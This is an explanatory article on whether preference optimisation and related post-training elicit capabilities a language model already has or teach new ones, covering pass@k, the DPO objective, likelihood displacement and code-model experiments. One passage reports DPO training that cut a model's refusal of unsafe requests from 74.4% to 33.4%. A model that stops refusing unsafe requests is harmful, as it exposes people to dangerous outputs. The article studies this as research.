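# Does preference optimisation elicit capabilities a model already has, or teach it new ones?

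## What it means for a model to have a capability already

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on prompts that each come with two or more answers, ranked from better to worse. Training raises the probability of the better answers relative to the worse ones. Developers apply it late in a model's development, mostly to improve the style and helpfulness of its answers, but scores on programming and mathematics tests often rise too. Researchers disagree about where those gains come from. Training may elicit capabilities the model already has, making it more likely to give solutions it could already produce. It may also teach the model abilities or knowledge it lacked.

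Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a model fresh from its initial training to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. A team keeps the same chassis all season but still makes the car much faster by improving everything around it. Similarly, the Allen Institute for AI left most of the initial training of its small model OLMoE unchanged and reworked the later stages, and the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Lambert attributes such gains to potential the model had from the start, but thinks this view probably holds only for fairly light training recipes, since developers of leading models now use far more computing power on the later stages than they used to. The OLMoE scores can't show whether the later training brought out old skills or taught new ones, because new training data can do both and either could raise the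 average.

### From raw text to preference pairs

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continues an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then runs on into fragments about senators, gambling law and plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute built on that base model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model already contained the fact, and the later training changed the form of the answer.

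Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with the outputs they want and train the model to reproduce those outputs. Preference optimisation follows, usually using preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, and a person, another model or an automatic check has marked one as better (the chosen output) and the other as worse (the rejected output). In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the pairs to train a separate reward model that scores outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model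 generates answers and an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a known solution, rewards the correct ones.

A training run's starting model is the model it begins from. This can be a base model, but in most studies of preference optimisation it has already gone through SFT, and the choice affects what a comparison can show. Suppose a base model cannot write working programs in some obscure language, SFT enables it to write a few, and preference optimisation then makes it do so reliably. In this case, preference optimisation only elicited a capability the SFT model already had, although the two steps together taught the base model a new one.

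Preference pairs can also be on-policy, meaning that the model in training wrote both outputs, or off-policy, meaning that other models or people wrote them. Lambert records a looser usage in which pairs also count as on-policy if they come from the version of the model that existed just before preference optimisation. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models of 2025, took their chosen outputs from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected outputs from one with 0.6 billion. When the chosen outputs come from a stronger model, preference optimisation is close to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The only outside information in an on-policy pair is the judgement of which output is better, whereas an off-policy pair can also contain a fact or a method that the model would never have come up with.

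### Sampling at a temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out. At each step the network assigns a score u to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

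p(i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

Here p(i) is the probability of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set freely. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 98% and 2%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 73% and 27%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the top token, so it returns the same output every time.

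Holtzman and colleagues also proposed nucleus sampling, which most people now call top-p sampling. At each step it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 0.95, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. A model that can produce a correct solution under plain sampling may therefore be unable to produce it under top-p, if the solution depends on one unusual token.

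### Counting successes with pass@k

One attempt at a problem doesn't reliably show what a model can produce, because sampling is random. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. Draw n outputs, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. There are C(n, k) ways of choosing k outputs from the n, and C(n−c, k) of those choices contain wrong outputs only. The share of choices with at least one correct output is therefore

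pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

If 5 of 100 sampled outputs for a problem are correct, the estimated pass@1 is 0.05. About 58% of the possible sets of ten contain no correct output, so the estimated pass@10 is about 0.42. The estimated pass@100 is 1, since the only possible set of a hundred is the whole sample, which includes the five correct outputs. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler method, putting the observed rate of 0.05 straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives estimates that are too low on average, because errors in the estimate of p do not cancel once the formula raises 1 − p to a power. For ten tries, this method gives 0.40.

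The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be very large. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on 164 hand-written Python problems. It solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Three of the problems shown in the paper had single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A user who tries the last of these once will almost certainly conclude that the model cannot do it, but a hundred tries give about a 39% chance of at least one success. The best sampling temperature also changed with k. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps more when there are more tries.

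A related quantity is coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once within a large, stated number of samples. Researchers often treat it as the upper limit of what the model can do.

### Why the claim needs a budget

A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text also has a positive probability unless a sampling rule such as top-p excludes unlikely tokens. Given enough time, even a network with random weights would generate a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Saying that a model "can already do" a task is therefore true of practically every model and task unless we specify how many attempts the model gets.

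Whether a model appears to have a capability already can depend on how many samples it is allowed. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared a model of 1.5 billion parameters before and after RLVR. (They call the earlier one a base model, though it was itself a product of distillation.) On the "dice" puzzles, the starting model solved nothing with up to four samples per problem, 48% of the problems with 1,024 samples, and all of them with 8,192. The trained model solved 18% with one sample and all of them with 32. A test limited to four samples would have suggested that training added a new capability, whereas the results at 8,192 suggest that the model already had it and that training cut the number of samples needed by a factor of several hundred.

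Taking more samples does not remove the problem, because a run of failures only sets an upper limit on the success rate. If all n attempts fail, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A hundred failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures are still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.037%, or one success in 2,700 tries.

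The budget has to include the temperature as well. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested Qwen3-4B, a post-trained model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. With 1,024 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6, the model solved 60.0% of them. Pooling the samples from thirteen temperatures between 0 and 1.2 raised this to 73.3%, or four more problems. Some of that gain could be luck. One problem had two correct outputs in 1,024 at a temperature of 0.7 and none at 0.9, but if the true rate were two in 1,024 at both settings, a run of 1,024 samples would still contain no correct outputs about one time in seven. However, when the researchers drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature, slightly more than the pooled total, they found no further valid solutions. Temperature therefore seems to affect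 which problems the model can solve, at least for this model and this small test.

A model can also reach a correct final answer without valid reasoning. In that longer run, the model reached correct final answers to more problems, but GPT-5, acting as a judge, compared the reasoning with human solutions and found these successes invalid. The three researchers attributed them to guessing. Guessing works best when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Someone picking at random among 30 values would hit the right one within 100 tries about 97% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model in the paper's experiments, reached a pass@k of 1 on these problems by 8,192 samples.

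Dragoi and colleagues' remedy is to require a minimum level of reliability. Their metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which a model's outputs are correct at least a proportion τ of the time. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that solves half the problems every time both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at τ = 0.8 the first model's Cover@τ is 0 and the second's is 0.5. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 1,000, the weighted mean of τ is about 0.001, so pass@1,000 depends almost entirely on whether a model succeeds occasionally, and hardly at all on whether it succeeds often. On harder variants of five kinds of mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got at least a fifth of its outputs right on 14.9% of the problems, but at least four fifths right on only 1.1%.

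A reliability threshold screens out lucky guesses, but a high τ would make almost every case of elicitation look like a new skill. This is because elicitation is by definition an increase in the reliability of something a model could already do. A large k has the opposite effect, making almost every skill look like one the model already had. A large k seems more informative for open-ended outputs such as programs, where chance successes are rare. For short numerical answers, it also requires a check on the reasoning.

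### Reachable behaviour and its four regimes

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search, optimisation and how far training may move the model from its starting point. Training elicits capabilities when it raises the probability of behaviours already in this set, and creates, or teaches, them when it enlarges the set. Li and Liu object to crediting reinforcement learning with discovery and dismissing SFT as imitation, because either method can use outputs the model already produces or outputs from a search, a tool or a stronger model. The same reasoning applies to preference optimisation, since preference pairs can also come from any of these sources.

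Li and Liu divide behaviours into four regimes, including common and rare ones. The model produces common behaviours steadily under ordinary sampling, and training mostly stabilises them. Li and Liu place much instruction-following, formatting and style here. Rare behaviours hardly ever appear in a single attempt, but turn up when somebody draws many samples and picks out the good ones. Training that favours these rare successes can make them frequent, and a benchmark score may then jump even though the model has gained nothing it could not reach before. Li and Liu think people most easily mistake this case for a new capability, so they ask for a test of the original model with a larger sampling budget.

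Other behaviours require a series of improbable intermediate steps, as in long proofs or programs with many parts. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. A complete solution then appears once in ten billion samples, more than any experiment will draw. If a procedure can check each step and keep the correct ones, the model needs only about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. Search, rewards for single steps and interaction with tools can all do this, and Li and Liu hold that reinforcement learning creates capabilities mainly when developers combine it with such mechanisms. The last group of behaviours is entirely out of the model's reach. SFT has no examples of them to copy and reinforcement learning has no successes to reward, so progress depends on new data, further pretraining or a different architecture.

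The boundaries between these regimes are not sharp. A solution that takes ten improbable steps is also a very rare output, and it would count as reachable for anyone who could draw ten billion samples. Li and Liu define out-of-reach behaviours as those with a probability of zero, but they acknowledge that a softmax never assigns zero. In practice, this regime can only mean behaviours too improbable to appear in any feasible number of samples. They do not offer accessible support as "a new formal object with a unique estimator", and their paper is an argument without experiments. It does not specify the number of samples at which a rare behaviour becomes unreachable.

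Wu, Xuan and colleagues come closer to a measurable definition. They fix the sampling settings, choose a threshold ε, and count a question as accessible if the model's chance of answering it correctly exceeds ε. An experiment approximates this by drawing n samples and noting which questions receive at least one correct answer. Following this approach, elicitation means making a model reliably show a behaviour it could already produce within a stated number of samples, and teaching means giving it behaviour or knowledge it could not produce within that limit. The same training run can then count as teaching with a limit of 100 samples and as elicitation with a limit of 10,000. This is awkward, but a definition without a limit would not be useful, because the softmax gives every possible output some probability.

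### Why evaluators care

The distinction matters to people who test models for dangerous capabilities. If a capability is latent, somebody else may be able to unlock it cheaply after the test, whereas teaching a model something it lacks takes suitable data and computing power. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques ranging from better prompts to fine-tuning for tool use. They estimated that most of these raised benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have done. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many actors could make such improvements. Larger-scale training can take a bigger share. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what pretraining its base model took.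 The choice of test method also matters, because prompting, steering and fine-tuning can each expose a different part of what a model can do, as *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes. Tests also cover far fewer queries than real use, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) examines how risks grow with the number of queries. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 outputs will probably not show up in a test of 1,000, but should appear about ten times in a million.

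### Kinds of test

Researchers have tried to tell elicitation from teaching in several ways:

- they derive from the training objective which outputs can gain probability and which cannot;
- they train code models on preferences among the models' own solutions and count the problems newly solved;
- they return to the starting model with a larger sampling budget and try it on exactly those problems;
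- they train on pairs that other models wrote, including pairs about facts that the starting model gets wrong;
- they measure how varied a model's outputs are before and after tuning, at several temperatures;
- they leave the untuned model as it is, change only the way they sample from it, and compare it with the tuned one;
- they apply RLVR to tasks on which the starting model never succeeds;
- they hide a skill in a model on purpose and see how little training brings it back, or estimate how much information training adds;
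- they look inside the network for mechanisms that training has built or merely switched on.

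## What the preference objective does to the probabilities of outputs

Most methods of preference optimisation aim to raise the average reward of a model's outputs while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends only on the output's reward, so an output that practically never appeared before training usually remains very unlikely. This is the main theoretical reason to expect preference optimisation to elicit capabilities rather than teach them. However, the argument assumes that each prompt can be treated separately and that training reaches the ideal solution, and neither is true of real networks.

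### The ideal solution for one prompt

Take a single prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the probability of output y under the starting model (the literature also calls this the reference model), π(y) its probability after training, and r(y) its reward. The goal is to maximise

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises the trained model for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs drawn from the trained model. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs, and large if the trained model often produces outputs that the starting model rarely produced. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

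*Direct Preference Optimization* derives the solution in a few steps. Dividing the goal by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β. Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice for π is π* itself. The new probability of an output is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

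Suppose the starting model gives a short correct solution to a mathematics problem 2% of the time, a long correct solution 18% of the time and a wrong answer 80% of the time. The reward is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones, and β is 0.25, so exp(1/0.25) is about 54.6.

| Output | Before | Reward | Before × exp(reward/β) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.02 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.093 |
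| Long, correct | 0.18 | 1 | 9.83 | 0.839 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.068 |

The success rate rises from 20% to about 93%, which would be a very large gain on a benchmark. The short and long solutions keep their ratio of 1 to 9, because they have the same reward. If the correct outputs also include an ingenious proof with a probability of 10⁻⁹, training raises its probability to about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Lowering β would not make the proof much more likely, because its ratio to the other correct outputs would stay the same.

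A rare output gains more probability when its reward is higher than that of every common output. Li and Liu show that it overtakes a common output when its advantage in reward exceeds β times the log of the ratio between their old probabilities. If the proof were the only correct output, that log would be about 20.7, and a reward advantage of 1 would be enough only for β below about 0.048. Near this threshold, small changes in β have a large effect on the proof's final probability, which would be 1.7% at β = 0.06, 33% at 0.05 and 99% at 0.04. In principle, then, the objective can make an almost impossible output the usual one. But somebody would have to find the proof before rewarding it, and finding it by sampling would take about a billion attempts.

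### From rewards to preference pairs

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible text. DPO gets round this by working with pairs. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, in which a rater prefers output y_w to output y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and an advantage of 1 gives 73%. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

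r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, which disappears from the difference between their rewards. What remains is a loss that depends only on probabilities the network can calculate:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

Here y_w is the chosen output and y_l the rejected one. Each logarithm measures how much training has raised or lowered an output's probability relative to the starting model. The difference between the logarithms, times β, is the margin in favour of the chosen output. The function σ turns this margin into a predicted probability that a rater would prefer the chosen output, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the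 probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at β = 0.25 falls to 0.53. Each update raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

The old probabilities in this loss come from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends starting from the SFT model that generated the pairs or, if that model isn't available, from a model fine-tuned on the chosen outputs.

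β also loses some of its meaning when the labels never conflict. Under Bradley–Terry, a correct output with a reward advantage of 1 should still lose 27% of its comparisons. An automatic check that always prefers correct outputs implies an unlimited advantage, so the loss keeps falling as the rejected output approaches a probability of zero. Where the model ends up then depends on how long and how fast developers train it, as well as on β.

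### Best-of-n sampling as a comparison

Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without training. A user draws n outputs from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. On the mathematics problem above, at least one of twelve outputs is correct with probability 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. One output from the ideal tuned model is therefore about as good as the best of twelve from the starting model.

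Best-of-n is a useful standard for elicitation because it returns only outputs that the starting model wrote. An output's chance of appearing among n samples is at most n times its probability, so best-of-12 could raise the proof's probability from 10⁻⁹ to at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

Researchers often used the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, whereas the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when no two outputs have the same reward and each output is so improbable that n samples hardly ever contain a repeat. For the mathematics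 problem with n = 12, the bound is 1.57 and the actual divergence is 1.26, almost the same as the ideal tuned model's 1.27. Making the proof with probability 10⁻⁹ certain would take a divergence of 20.7. The bound implies that best-of-n would need at least about 2.7 billion samples to diverge that far.

### Sharpening, and why the starting model matters

The methods so far need somebody to score the outputs. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model scores its own outputs. The model receives no outside information, so any improvement has to come from what it already contains. The paper's explanation is that models are often better at judging outputs than at producing them, and that training can "sharpen" a model towards the outputs it rates highest.

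In the version they analyse most closely, an output's reward is the log of its probability under the starting model. The ideal solution then sharpens the distribution by raising every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaling the results. At β = 0.25 the power is 5. If all the wrong answers in the example were the same, sharpening would raise that answer's probability from 80% to 99.9%. People can also sample from sharpened distributions without training. Sharpening helps only where a model's more probable outputs tend to be right. On a mathematics benchmark, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini gave correct outputs noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 outputs often beat greedy decoding (a temperature of zero).

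Huang and colleagues also show how much the result depends on the starting model. If the best output has probability p, a user needs 1/p samples on average to see it once. They call the average of 1/p over prompts the coverage coefficient. Unlike coverage as a share of problems solved, a lower value is better. They prove that any method that learns only by sampling from the starting model and reading its probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. For example, if the best output has a probability of 20% on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, the coefficient is about 10,000.

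Both SFT on the most probable samples and a variant of DPO reach a sharpened model when the coefficient is small enough, although the guarantee for DPO needs stronger assumptions. An online version, which gives the model a bonus for exploring unusual outputs, can work without good coverage, but it requires extra structure in the set of possible models so that the learner can use what it learns about some outputs to draw conclusions about others.

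Theory about external rewards leads to a similar condition. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analysed a simplified language model in which only the last layer is trained and only completely correct answers are rewarded. If the starting model gives the correct answer a probability of α, the number of attempts needed in training grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the starting model is hardly better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Rewarding each correct token removes this exponential growth.

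*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a direct test on a single AIME problem. After SFT made the correct derivation more likely, reinforcement learning quickly brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to about 85% correct. Without this SFT, the model stalled near 10% during reinforcement learning because it rarely sampled the full derivation and so received few rewards. Here SFT supplied the solution and reinforcement learning made it reliable, which matches the theory, although a single problem is thin evidence.

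Training can fail even from a good starting model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, studies REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind the reinforcement learning methods most used on language models. On a prompt constructed for the paper, the starting model finds the best output within six attempts on average. During training, the average reward rises at every step while the probability of the best output falls almost to zero, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. The ideal formula doesn't show this collapse because it describes only the end point of training. The collapse can happen because an output's gain in probability depends on its current probability as well as its reward, so a common, fairly good output can gain faster than a rarer, better one. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this,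 since it has to be weak to allow much improvement. Under the paper's assumptions, repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest version of the trained model does prevent it.

### Shared weights link the prompts

The derivation of π* allows the model to have any output distribution on each prompt, independently of the other prompts. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes correct outputs more likely on one prompt also changes the output probabilities on others, including prompts outside the training set, where neither the reward nor the penalty applies.

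Training on some problems could have an effect much closer to teaching on others. Suppose a problem outside the training set takes twenty steps, and the starting model gets each step right half the time. The probability of a complete solution is about one in a million. If training on other problems raises the reliability of each step to 90%, that probability rises more than 100,000 times, to 12%. On a training prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, the formula at β = 0.25 limits any output's gain to a factor of 55. With a limit of 10,000 samples, the new success would count as teaching, even if on every training prompt the model only learned to favour outputs it already produced.

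The effect can also be harmful. The clearest measurements come from RLVR rather than preference optimisation, but both change weights that all prompts share. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that RLVR raised average accuracy but lowered pass@256, averaged over four benchmarks. It attributes the drop in pass@256 to interference between problems: as training went on, learning to solve some increasingly reduced the probability of correct solutions to others. *ReSI-Math* (2026) reports a starker case with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. Retraining it on one problem raised its successes on that problem from 11 to 16 out of 16, but lowered its successes on a family of problems it had already mastered from 64 to 23 out of 64.

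Whether training on one problem helps or hinders learning another seems to depend partly on how similar the two are. In an experiment in *POPE* (2026), a model learned a hard problem much more slowly when it also trained on an easy but unrelated one. According to the paper, the mechanisms behind this interference also allow related tasks to help each other. The largest gap in the theoretical case for elicitation is that we cannot predict what will happen on a new problem from the training objective alone, because the size and direction of these effects depend on the network and the data.

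### Probability can move outside the pair

DPO's loss depends only on how the chosen output's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Doubling the chosen output's probability and halving the rejected one's gives a loss of 0.53 at β = 0.25. Halving the chosen output's probability and dividing the rejected one's by eight gives the same loss, but both outputs become less likely, and the lost probability must go to outputs outside the pair.

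*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible responses. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the training data contain one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A model with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, even though the preferred response has become less likely. This outcome is compatible with the exponential formula if the third response has a slightly higher reward than the first, which the data don't rule out.

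*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every ideal solution for proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also minimises the DPO loss, but that some solutions that minimise the DPO loss are not ideal for PPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples fresh outputs from the model during training, scores them with a reward model and applies the KL penalty to them. In the paper's example, the starting model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the first response is again preferred to the second. DPO allows the trained model to give them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, so the third response, which the starting model could never produce, becomes the most common. The KL penalty makes this impossible for PPO.

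If DPO moved probability to a useful output missing from the preference pairs, it would have taught the network something the pairs did not contain. But nothing in the loss directs probability towards good outputs, and a softmax never assigns exactly zero probability, so the network could already have produced that output. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. In one case, a response was missing from the preference data, and DPO raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The model already produced that response fairly often before DPO.

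Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty. They prove that the DPO loss fits two goals equally well. The original goal penalises changes to all outputs, while the other penalises changes only to outputs in the preference data. If some output outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the ideal solution to the second goal cuts the probability of both outputs in each pair to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value.

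Preference training often lowers the probability a language model gives to the chosen outputs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiment, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt whose chosen and rejected answers were one token each. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

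Their analysis links displacement to how similarly the model represents the two outputs internally. If the representations are nearly the same, lowering the probability of the rejected output also lowers that of the chosen one. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations prevented the drop. DPO did not give the model a new ability here, since the model already failed to refuse about a quarter of the requests before this training.

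Other work also suggests that the lost probability mostly goes to outputs that were already likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarises an analysis by Ren and Sutherland, who found that when DPO lowers the probability of rejected outputs, it concentrates probability on the most likely token at each position. They call this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same pattern in Pythia-410M, a small open model, where chosen and rejected outputs both become less likely while the model's most confident outputs become more likely.

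Yin and colleagues checked three code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters for squeezing, in which DPO moves probability to the output the model already favours. DPO made every type of program they tracked less likely, including programs that ran faster than the chosen ones. They argue that DPO can still help a model explore better solutions when the chosen program isn't the best possible, because the model's favourite output may be better. This is possible, but their measurements don't show probability moving to the faster programs. Squeezing would look like successful elicitation if the favourite output were good, but it would make the model wrong more often if that output were wrong.

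The second outcome is a particular risk in mathematics, because few of the possible outputs are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO tended to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning. A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen output. In the setup of *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, this largely stopped the decline, though the paper did not test the same training without the term.

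Sampling fresh outputs during training, as PPO does, also limits the drift, because the penalty then applies to what the model now produces. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. These differences are modest and may not be caused by displacement. The PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering, which could explain part of the gain in reasoning.

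## Training code models on preferences among their own solutions

Code is convenient for testing the theory because unit tests can check programs automatically. A model writes many programs for the same problem, and the test results sort them into chosen and rejected outputs, which form on-policy pairs. Developers also use such pairs in practice. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a code model trained with SFT on about 3 million examples and then with DPO on about 20,000 such pairs.

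In *Code-Optimise*, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) trained four base models on preferences among their own solutions and tested them with both one and a hundred samples per problem. They assume that a pretrained model can already produce accurate and efficient solutions and only needs guidance in choosing between them. They write that "new information is not learned" with their method, unlike with training on a larger model's outputs. However, they did not test this assumption, and some of their results give reason to doubt it.

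### How the training works

Gee and colleagues started with StarCoder models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and Code Llama models of 7 billion and 13 billion. They took the training problems from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python exercises with a few tests each. For each of 384 problems, each model wrote 100 programs at temperature 0.6. The researchers ran every program 50 times to see whether it passed the tests and how long it took.

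They then kept only problems with at least two passing programs and one failing program. This left 183 problems for the smallest model and 261 for the largest, so each model learned only from problems it could already solve at least twice in a hundred attempts. The 13-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at about 28% of the training problems, so these were not used to train it. If a trained model can solve new kinds of problem, the ability must have carried over from problems it could already solve.

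The researchers compared three versions of DPO, which used pairs of passing and failing programs, pairs of quick and slow programs, or both. They also ran SFT on either all the passing programs or only the fastest quarter. They drew a new random pair for every problem in each of 30 passes through the data, which gave StarCoder-1B better scores than fixed pairs did.

They tested the models on the remaining 500 MBPP problems and on HumanEval, the 164 hand-written problems on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex. They again drew 100 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6, so pass@100 is the share of problems that a model solved at least once.

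### Gains with one sample and with a hundred

The table shows results in per cent for the base models, for SFT on the fastest quarter of passing programs, and for DPO on passed/failed pairs.

| Model | Test | Base, pass@1 | SFT, pass@1 | DPO, pass@1 | Base, pass@100 | SFT, pass@100 | DPO, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | MBPP | 11.8 | 17.9 | 16.9 | 49.8 | 47.6 | 54.0 |
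| StarCoder-3B | MBPP | 16.9 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 60.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | MBPP | 21.4 | 25.4 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B | MBPP | 23.7 | 28.8 | 34.1 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 69.0 |
| StarCoder-1B | HumanEval | 12.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 45.7 |
| StarCoder-3B | HumanEval | 17.2 | 19.2 | 21.5 | 61.0 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | HumanEval | 25.1 | 26.8 | 30.1 | 79.3 | 82.9 | 86.6 |
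| CodeLlama-13B | HumanEval | 27.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 88.4 |

SFT and DPO both raised pass@1 in every case. The two versions of SFT lowered pass@100 in 10 of 16 comparisons with the base model, while the three versions of DPO raised it in 23 of 24. The contrast is clearest for StarCoder-3B on HumanEval, where SFT lowered pass@100 from 61.0% to 56.1% and DPO on passed/failed pairs raised it to 70.1%, which is 15 more problems than the base model solved.

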